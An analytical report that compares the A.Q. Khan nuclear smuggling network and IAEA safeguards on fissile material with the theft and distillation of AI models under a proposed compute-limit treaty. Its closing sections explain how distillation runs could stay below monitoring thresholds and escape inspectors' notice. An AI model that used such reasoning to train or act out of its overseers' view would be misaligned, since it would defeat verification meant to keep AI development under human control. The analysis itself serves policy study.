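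Meanwhile, Libya received two examples of a more advanced centrifuge, the L-2, in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000, along with the pipework, drive systems and other equipment for a full plant. The network subcontracted the work to firms in 13 countries, including Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa. Large quantities of L-2 parts began to arrive in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts, without which a centrifuge can't enrich uranium. The IAEA found this account consistent with the equipment, the interviews, and the payment and shipping records.

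Libya was also short of uranium in the form centrifuges need, a gas called uranium hexafluoride. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger by 1981 but never acquired a way to convert it into the gas. It bought a conversion plant from a Japanese company in 1986, partly assembled it and never ran it. The network delivered about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in 2000 and 2001, after Libya had discussed buying 20. The inspectors traced the cylinders' route but could not find out where the uranium came from. They compared its impurities with samples in historical databases and found no match.

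Libya received the weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002. Albright describes it as a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a missile warhead. Libya said it had done nothing with the documents. To check, the IAEA visited military workshops and research institutes, including some that worked on missiles, and found no sign of weapons work. It concluded that Libya could not have designed or manufactured the components. When Libya gave up its program in December 2003, it had held the plans for around two years but had produced no enriched uranium.

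How useful a stolen design is depends heavily on who has it. Pakistan built an industry from stolen centrifuge drawings, whereas Libya made little progress until somebody shipped it finished machines. Some of the information Libya left unused concerned production. Besides the L-1 drawings, it had boxes of microfiche with detailed plans for a plant that could have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Engineers had drawn these up in 1986 for a client whose name they did not know. The plans lacked their most sensitive parts, and Libya built nothing from them.

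How close Libya came to a bomb is disputed. Fitzpatrick told Congress in June 2007 that if Muammar Gaddafi had not given up the program, Khan's help could possibly have given Libya a bomb by then. That seems to overestimate Libyan engineering. Within three and a half years, Libya would have had to obtain thousands of rotors and much more uranium hexafluoride, get the plant running, and learn to make weapon components that the IAEA thought were beyond its abilities. The network might have sold Libya some of this help, since it had already supplied a precision workshop for the centrifuge program.

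Even so, the equipment was the more serious sale, because the weapon documents would have been useful only once Libya had bomb material. Libya had been under IAEA safeguards since July 1980 but was buying parts for 10,000 centrifuges without declaring them. A completed plant of that size would have turned undeclared uranium into bomb material without inspectors measuring it. The IAEA's board, in a resolution that the United Nations (2004) circulated, found that Libya had breached its safeguards agreement over an extended period.

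### The BBC China and the informers

In October 2003 the authorities stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and seized the parts at the Italian port of Taranto. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons program. According to the news agency report in Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Talks* (2009), the seizure forced Libya to own up. It made further denial difficult, but Libya had already been talking secretly to Britain and the United States for some months.

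Urs Tinner, one of Friedrich's two sons, told Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the cargo. The family's work for the CIA is well established, but it is unclear how much it contributed. Friedrich told the Swiss court that he had made the first contact himself and that the family had received one million dollars under a contract of 18 June 2003 with a CIA front company. Press reports had put the start of Urs's cooperation around 2000. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, consider the recruitment a success that helped to break up the network. The judges were less impressed, because the Tinners would not give details proving that their help had been significant, and the court thought they had acted mainly for money and out of fear.

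Intelligence agencies may have been following Khan for much longer. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister who was economics minister in 1975, told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that the agency could follow him. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* also reports Lubbers saying that Khan was never indicted, which seems to conflict with Khan's 1983 conviction, so Lubbers's memory may not be reliable on every point. If Lubbers was right about the CIA, its surveillance did not stop Khan from supplying three countries.

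Shipping machinery gave investigators many leads, because a plant of 10,000 centrifuges requires factories, invoices, bank transfers and containers, all involving people who may talk. The bomb designs left much less evidence. The Tinners gave the CIA centrifuge components they had not yet sent to Libya, but Albright reports that they apparently did not mention that they also had nuclear weapon designs.

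### The files on the Tinners' computers

Swiss investigators seized the family's computers and papers in 2004. The encrypted files included designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one in Libya. According to Albright, Pakistani officials were shocked because they realised that the designs must have come from their own arsenal. The IAEA also found that members of the network had held substantial information on making a nuclear weapon, and that much of the network's sensitive material was electronic, which made it easier to use and pass on.

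The Swiss government, whose justice ministry learned of the designs in July 2006, then tried to destroy them. The United States suggested that Switzerland hand them to a state entitled to have nuclear weapons, and offered to let Swiss prosecutors keep consulting them. On 14 November 2007 the cabinet instead ordered the destruction of everything the police had seized from the Tinners, saying it wanted to keep the plans out of the wrong hands. The Swiss Parliament's *Fall Tinner* (2009) criticised this as disproportionate, since there was no specific threat to the plans and the cabinet had taken sixteen months to consider the danger. Albright and Rietz estimate that about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives were destroyed.

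The cabinet's order to destroy the files did not eliminate every copy. On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor found 39 folders of copies in his office's archive, including papers on building nuclear weapons. The police had made this spare set in 2006 to save the prosecutors from copying the file themselves, and nobody remembered it when the order came to collect everything. The Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) notes that the archive had a locked door with an alarm, so the copies had been physically secure. Other copies had reached the courts through appeals. Foreign governments and the IAEA held still more, and the cabinet could not order them to destroy anything.

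Switzerland destroyed its rediscovered copies under IAEA supervision once the judgments against the Tinners were final. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the copies included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. A few documents on enrichment went to the IAEA at its request.

A cooperative government had made all of these copies and kept them in its own buildings, but nobody can say how many the smugglers made. Albright doubted that the Tinners had stored the designs only on the computers, and a senior IAEA official told him that others were bound to have received them. The Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* cites a report from Albright's institute that investigators had found the same electronic design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. In 2012, about eight years after the network broke up, Albright and Rietz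 still thought that the family might have designs hidden away. The reported find in Bangkok is the strongest evidence for these suspicions, but no search could have disproved them.

The paper documents from Libya raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The IAEA sealed them and had them moved to Washington. Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* (2004) reported that in August 2004 the agency still had to establish whether Libya had passed the warhead design to anyone else. Inspectors could check the centrifuges that had arrived against orders and shipping records, but a seal on a set of blueprints shows only that nobody has opened that set since. Barnett sees the same problem with deleting a dangerous AI model.

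### What Iran and North Korea gained

Iran and North Korea each dealt with the network in two stages with a gap between them, according to Quartz's *For Islam and against America*. Both were more capable customers than Libya, and neither gave inspectors the free access that Libya did after 2003, so their purchases are less well documented.

Iran told inspectors that the network had first made it an offer in 1987 and had supplied drawings and parts for about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. Khan's associates also sold Iran some of the equipment left undelivered in Dubai when Libya's 1991 deal collapsed, and Iranian scientists confirmed to the IAEA that Iran had received it. Iran kept most of this program secret until 2002.

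Fitzpatrick believed that Khan's help had let Iran skip many steps in developing enrichment, but he did not say how many years it saved. Libya's experience gives a rough idea. Libya worked with a foreign expert for about a decade and ended with no working centrifuge, then had one running within about three years of receiving assembled machines. Iran had better engineers and might have succeeded alone sooner than Libya, so Khan's help may have saved it less time. Even with that help, Iran still had no enrichment plant in operation fifteen years after the first offer. A saving of several years seems plausible, but anything more exact would be a guess.

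The IAEA also found a document in Iran on part of the weapons manufacturing process, though the network's papers on the subject were more up to date. There is no public proof that Iran bought the advanced designs from the Tinners' computers. Albright argued that the designs would have suited both Iran and North Korea, which were struggling to make a warhead small enough for their missiles. That gives both countries a motive to buy them, but he left open the question of whether a sale took place.

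The view that enrichment technology did the most damage is harder to apply to North Korea, whose first bomb did not depend on it. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time, wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. That is enough to copy but far too few to produce bomb material. The nuclear device North Korea tested in October 2006 used plutonium from its own reactor, produced without the network's help.

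Fitzpatrick nevertheless held the sale partly responsible for the test. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea had frozen its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. In his account, Khan's transfer of enrichment technology caused that agreement to collapse, and North Korea then went back to making plutonium. This outcome also depended on decisions in Washington and Pyongyang that could have gone differently. If he is right, the sale hastened the bomb by ending the agreement, so its effect cannot be measured in years of engineering saved.

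A couple of dozen sample centrifuges from Pakistan probably helped North Korea get started on enrichment. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a new enrichment hall at Yongbyon and told them that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges. It had built the hall while no inspectors were in the country.

If North Korea did obtain one of the compact warhead designs, it was better placed to use it than Libya had been, because it already had fissile material and people who could build a weapon. Libya had neither, so the blueprints it got from the same network went unused.

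## How fissile material is tracked and where tracking has failed

The Nth Country Experiment tested whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified information, without stealing a design. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, ran it from May 1964 to April 1967, decades before Libya bought its blueprints. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) lists the participants as D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, who had recently finished their doctorates.

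According to a State Department notice published by the National Security Archive, the three physicists, working part-time, produced a "workable" design in about three years. Outsiders can't fully check this. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) reports that the Energy Department released part of the laboratory's summary in 1995 but blacked out its specific conclusions on whether the design was practicable. The physicists also didn't build anything. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), an article about the experiment, calls designing a bomb on paper trivial compared with producing the fissile material and assembling the device.

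If three beginners could get that far using a library, keeping designs secret could not stop a determined government for long. Controls on fissile material were more likely to work, and the IAEA has spent more than sixty years developing them.

### Declarations, measurements and seals

The IAEA set up its first safeguards system in 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, greatly extended it by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty choose which plants to open to inspectors, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

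Tracking begins when a state declares to the IAEA what material it has, where it is and in what form. The state also gives the agency the design of each plant before any material goes in. The operator divides the plant into areas, measures everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically takes stock. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports and take their own measurements. They can often identify uranium or plutonium on the spot from the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off. They send samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria for more exact results.

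Inspectors cannot watch every plant all the time, so they leave seals and cameras behind. One type of seal has a fibre-optic loop and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. If the seal is intact and the camera recording has no gaps, inspectors don't have to measure the container again. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If the seal is broken, inspectors have to remeasure the contents, although the break does not prove that anyone has taken anything.

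They also take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces and having a laboratory check the wipes for particles of nuclear material. The particles can show that someone has enriched uranium further than the state declared, or has handled it in a building where it wasn't supposed to be. The IAEA first used this method in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

Safeguards do not apply fully to all nuclear material. Full accounting starts only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so it does not cover mines or ore processing. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine reactors, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

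### How much material matters, and how soon

No plant can account for every gram, so the IAEA needs a figure for how much missing material would be serious. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For uranium below that level, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

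The significant quantity allows for losses in processing and isn't meant as the minimum for a bomb, but critics still think it is much too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. That cut would make the measurement problem described below about eight times worse.

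The IAEA also sets itself deadlines for detecting the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, lists them as one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if that material is still inside used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The deadlines can be longer in countries where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

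These periods roughly follow how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates that conversion would take seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for pure compounds of either. An alarm just inside the one-month deadline could therefore come too late to stop the conversion, although the state would still have to assemble the weapon.

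### The balance equation

Material accountancy comes down to one sum for each area of a plant over a period, usually a year:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant opens the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. It should end the year with 400. If the operator measures only 380, 20 kilograms are unaccounted for.

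In a store of sealed containers, the difference between the recorded and measured inventory should be zero because inspectors can count the containers, and any discrepancy needs explaining. In a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, the difference is almost never zero, because some of the plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves in the waste and every measurement has some error. The plant can even measure more plutonium than its records show.

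The IAEA expects a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel to account for its plutonium with an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms a year, one standard deviation is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The missing 20 kilograms in the example would be two and a half significant quantities, but well within the normal scatter.

Inspectors could be 95 per cent sure of detecting a loss only if it reached about 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. This assumes that they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and that measurement errors follow the usual bell curve. To stay within that false-alarm limit, they should raise the alarm only when the measured shortage exceeds 1.65 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. A real loss of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to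 hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To raise the chance of an alarm to 95 per cent, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, or about 3.3 in all.

The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller losses:

| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
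| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

Someone who took enough plutonium for one bomb would therefore be hardly more likely to set off an alarm than someone who took nothing, if the annual balance were the only check.

These numbers are close to those of a real plant. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a threshold of 246 kilograms for Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Measurement does not seem to have improved much since. The IAEA established its expected uncertainties in the 1970s, and its 2022 glossary still lists 1 per cent for this type of plant. The figure for enrichment plants is lower, at 0.2 per cent.

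The agency once openly allowed for this problem. Until the mid-1980s its target for plutonium-separation plants was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms or 3.3 per cent of the year's plutonium, whichever was larger. It later dropped that target. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, suspects that dropping it helped to conceal an embarrassing weakness. In *Enhancing the Traditional IAEA Safeguards Regime* (1995), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described the change as part of a move to better methods, but agreed with Lyman that conventional accountancy could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity from a large plant.

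### Closing the gap

Balancing the books more often can make losses easier to detect. If the plant in the example did so every week, each balance would cover about 154 kilograms of plutonium, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 kilograms. Inspectors could then detect a loss of about 5 kilograms in a single week, less than a significant quantity.

A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. This method, called near-real-time accountancy, has errors of its own. At Thorp, a large British plant, as much as 600 kilograms of plutonium could be in process at one time. A 1 per cent error would be 6 kilograms, and the detectable loss, 3.3 times that, would be about 20 kilograms. This rough figure agrees with the published studies that the Office of Technology Assessment collected, which mostly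 put the detectable loss at a large plant between 15 and 30 kilograms. That is far better than 264 kilograms, but it is still two to four significant quantities.

Frequent material balances are better at detecting sudden theft than slow theft. A thief who wanted 8 kilograms over a year could take about 150 grams a week, far too little to show in any one weekly balance. Inspectors can look for a steady trend across many balances, since random errors partly cancel out. An instrument that always reads slightly high is harder to deal with, because its errors add up as small thefts do.

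Inspectors also rely heavily on seals, cameras and knowledge of the plant's layout. Near the start of the process, the solution may contain only 2 grams of plutonium per litre, so diverting a significant quantity would mean draining off about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive liquid. That would require pipes that were not on the plans and shielding where the liquid came out. Inspectors therefore check the plumbing against the design during construction, before radiation makes parts of it inaccessible. At the end of the process, when the plutonium is a powder stored in cans, they use cameras to monitor the storage area.

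Because of these measures, a thief has to defeat several independent checks, including some that do not depend on measuring plutonium to within 1 per cent. The measures do not produce a precise probability that could go in the table above.

Even so, real plants have had large discrepancies in their plutonium records that took years to resolve. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator thought it was stuck inside the equipment. The IAEA wanted to cut the equipment open and measure the plutonium, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced the shortage was below 10 kilograms. In 2003 Japan admitted that a nearby plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than reactor operators were supposed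 to have sent it since 1977. Japan later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste and radioactive decay.

At the Thorp plant, a pipe began to leak in 2004 and spilled 83 cubic metres of solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Nobody noticed until March 2005, about eight months later, although the plant's owners had said that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there. The accountancy staff detected the problem before the safety instruments gave any warning, but the deadline for detecting the loss of one significant quantity is a month, and 190 kilograms is almost 24 significant quantities.

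Lyman concludes that if a plant can't meet the detection goals, claims that it is safe from diversion are in doubt. But nobody has shown that any of this plutonium was stolen, and Britain already had nuclear weapons. Plants of this kind are also rare. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment counted only one operating in a country that had to accept full safeguards. The weakness would matter a great deal if more countries built such plants. So far, governments caught breaking the rules have mostly relied on undeclared plants and laboratories.

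### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but before 1991 inspectors mostly checked the material and sites that Iraq had declared. Iraq did its most important enrichment work elsewhere, and inspectors learned how far that work had progressed only after the Gulf War.

Iraq also cheated at a site that inspectors knew about. In a laboratory at Tuwaitha, it separated just over 2 grams of plutonium from the fuel of a research reactor, which was not necessarily a violation at that scale. It then secretly put undeclared uranium into the same reactor and separated another 3 grams, which was a violation. Five grams is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity and far too little for a bomb, but the experiments gave Iraqi chemists some practice.

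Iraq could also influence who came to inspect, because states may reject individual inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment cites testimony that Iraq allowed only Soviet and Hungarian nationals to inspect in the five years before Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. After the Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave the inspectors much wider powers. They could accept help from anyone, including intelligence agencies, which was harder under ordinary safeguards agreements.

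Until the discovery, the IAEA had mainly checked that a state's declaration was correct. The discovery led it to work, from 1993, on ways to check that a declaration was also complete. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that a state can sign. Under the protocol, a state reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places. If the agency then finds no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all the nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, as it first did for a country in 1999.

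Checking that a declaration is complete is much harder than checking that it is correct, because inspectors have to look for something without knowing where it is or whether it exists. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol could not guarantee that all undeclared activities would be found. States are also free not to sign it.

The IAEA got some early practice at checking completeness in South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Inspectors needed to know whether the country had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made, so they worked through almost 15 years of records from its enrichment plant. The figures were difficult to reconcile because the operators had not recorded how much uranium-235 was left in the waste, and because the plant had often shut down, once for two years. Even with the government's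 full cooperation, the IAEA could conclude only that the declared total was probably correct.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea let IAEA inspectors into its nuclear complex at Yongbyon in 1992. It said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium there once. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times and so might have more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea kept waste from the process, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

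The measurements exposed North Korea's false declaration within months of the first inspections. But the IAEA cannot force its way into a building. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1995 that inspectors might detect a violation and still no one could make the state comply in time. The 1994 freeze stopped further plutonium production for some years but did not settle how much North Korea already had. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb less than four years later.

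For the argument about theft, North Korea is both a success and a failure. Inspectors could track the material well enough to know that some was probably missing, and other governments had more than a decade's warning but did not manage to use it.

### Iran's undeclared sites and missing uranium

After Iran's secret enrichment program came to light in 2002, inspectors investigated other sites that Iran had not declared and found evidence of past undeclared nuclear material and activities at three of them. Environmental samples were an important part of that evidence because uranium particles can remain long after people clear out a building. In June 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that Iran had not given technically credible explanations, according to UN News (2025). Without them, Grossi said, the agency could not give an assurance that the program was entirely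 peaceful.

The IAEA had good information about Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At that level, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

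Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined the campaign before it ended twelve days later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day but never got there.

Inspectors returned to Iran later in the year, and the IAEA (2025) reported in November that they had visited many of the facilities the strikes had not hit. But Iran did not let them back into the bombed ones, and more military strikes followed in early 2026. By September the agency was saying it had lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium, according to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026).

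The two sides blame each other. Iran's ambassador to the agency blamed the American and Israeli attacks in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025). Iran also says that the war made inspections impossible. This fairly explains how the gap began, since the uranium was under safeguards until the bombing, but it is a less convincing reason for keeping inspectors out of the damaged sites almost a year and a half later.

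The agency's latest reports add little about the stockpile. The estimate of 440.9 kilograms still dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). On 13 November 2026 the agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan. It does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

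The agency aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of such material within a month. For nearly eighteen months, more than ten significant quantities of Iran's uranium have been unaccounted for. The uranium may be under rubble, or Iran may have moved some of it. If Iran has a working enrichment plant that inspectors cannot find, the missing stock is much more dangerous, because enriching it to weapons grade would take comparatively little work.

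### Why the material can be tracked at all

The argument's second premise, that inspectors can track fissile material, is true of declared material in a country that lets inspectors in, with some uncertainty at the largest plutonium plants. If a country hides its plants or shuts inspectors out, inspectors may get only a warning.

Inspectors' work depends on several properties of fissile material. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce because neither is available in nature, and a state needs large plants to make them in quantity. Chips are also scarce and come from large factories, though inspectors may not be able to count them as reliably. Iraq and Iran hid their enrichment work for years, but both had to buy equipment and put up buildings that someone might notice.

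Inspectors can also measure the material directly. Plutonium gives off radiation that identifies it, and a few particles on a facility's wall can be enough to show that a government's account of what happened there is false. Inspectors found that North Korea's declaration was false by analyzing the chemical history of its plutonium in a laboratory.

Each bomb also uses up some of the material. By the IAEA's estimate, a state with ten significant quantities can make roughly ten bombs before it has to produce more material. A stolen design can be used for any number of bombs, but it does not add to the state's stock of material.

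Finally, when somebody diverts plutonium from a plant, the plant holds less than its books record. The shortage may be too small to prove, as at the plant in the example, or inspectors may be unable to get in to check, as in Iran. But they had measured Iran's stock before the bombing, so they know roughly how much uranium they are looking for, and other governments can estimate how many weapons it might make.

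## What a thief gets with a model's weights

A government that steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium or plutonium before it can build a bomb. Whether the thief of an AI model faces a similar delay depends on what it steals. It might learn the developer's algorithmic insights, train its own model on the outputs of the developer's model (distillation), or copy the weights. Compute-based verification is meant mainly to detect training, so the amount of training the thief still has to do matters most for a treaty.

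### Algorithmic insights

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare stolen insights with stolen weights. They define an insight as any new technique or design know-how that makes AI systems noticeably better or cheaper, such as a way of cleaning training data or a trick for running the finished model faster. Insights are hard to protect because they are in researchers' heads and messages as well as in code. Experts at their workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

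In their account, a thief with the weights can run the model immediately, while a thief with an insight gains an advantage in every model it trains afterwards. The insight may be worth more in the long run, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A rival who had learned of this method before publication would have been in a position close to that of a state with a bomb design and no plutonium, because it would have gained no model, only a way to make each of its own models far more useful.

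Stolen insights can still weaken a treaty by reducing the computing power needed to train a given model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, when better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that stole two years' worth of insights would need an eighth of the compute. It could then fit a run that once took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP within MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴. This probably overstates the gain, because a thief is unlikely to get every improvement. The run would also be far above 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would start under MIRI's treaty, so inspectors would still have a chance of detecting it.

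### Distillation and the September advisory

Distillation is training one model to imitate another's answers, which doesn't require the other model's weights. The copier buys the answers as any customer would, or opens accounts under false names if the owner has barred it. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for instance to make a smaller version of their own model.

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments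 that models read and write, over millions of exchanges. They said Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its own Kimi K3. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and concluded that it had saved them time and money. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the real cost of the data. Anthropic had already disclosed in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which reports those numbers, argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a model gains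 from distillation.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions.

China rejected the charge the next day. Its Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman who attributed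 China's progress to its own technological strength.

The Commerce Ministry had already responded to similar accusations about Kimi K3 over the summer. It argued that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, which it saw as evidence against their depending on distillation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, observes that the ministry both denied the practice and defended it as widespread. Those positions are compatible, but they leave it unclear which facts China disputes. The timing argument is weak, because a developer can add distilled data late in training.

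Even the accusers do not think distillation produces an equal copy. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) but lack the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Moonshot AI similarly acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3's overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

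Moonshot still had to train K3, whatever it took from Claude. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to NVIDIA, which hosts a copy. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token for each weight in use, so MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a developer to train a model like K3 on only about 1.6 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its smaller predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion. Training K3 on that much data would take roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, and inspectors could look for a run that large.

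However, the distilled answers may account for only a small part of that run. If a company already had a finished model of K3's size, training it further on ten billion tokens from a stronger model would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's treaty would start monitoring. Anyone can now download a model to start from. Distillation still needs a training run, but the run may be too small for inspectors to notice unless the company also has to build the underlying model. The stronger model's owner may have a better chance of noticing, since it receives all the requests. Even so, when Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified, others replaced them within hours.

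### Copying the weights

A thief who has a model's weights doesn't have to train the model. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that weights combine everything expensive about a model, including the computing, the data and the research. By one estimate, the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. By contrast, running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

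Nevo said a thief might also need some understanding of machine learning and the model's exact architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, which the weights do not always fully reveal. He called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. The thief may also learn from the weights some of the insights that the owner used to train the model.

Nevo's list is short, but people have underestimated this kind of work before. Many physicists on the Manhattan Project expected the bomb itself to be easy once they had the material, but Los Alamos needed several thousand staff.

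### What the bomb designers could not write down

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers often spoke of judgement, a feel for what would work that they had built up over years. This knowledge was tacit, meaning that they could not fully put it into words or computer programs. One of them had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found that he couldn't. A new recruit with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had between fifty and seventy experienced designers, depending on whom MacKenzie and Spinardi asked.

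If such skill matters, a country that has only the documents should have trouble using them. MacKenzie and Spinardi tested this against the history of later bomb programs, in a study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but they repeated the work behind it, and Khariton needed many times the 70 people he first requested for the new weapons laboratory. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. Livermore's staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests were embarrassing failures.

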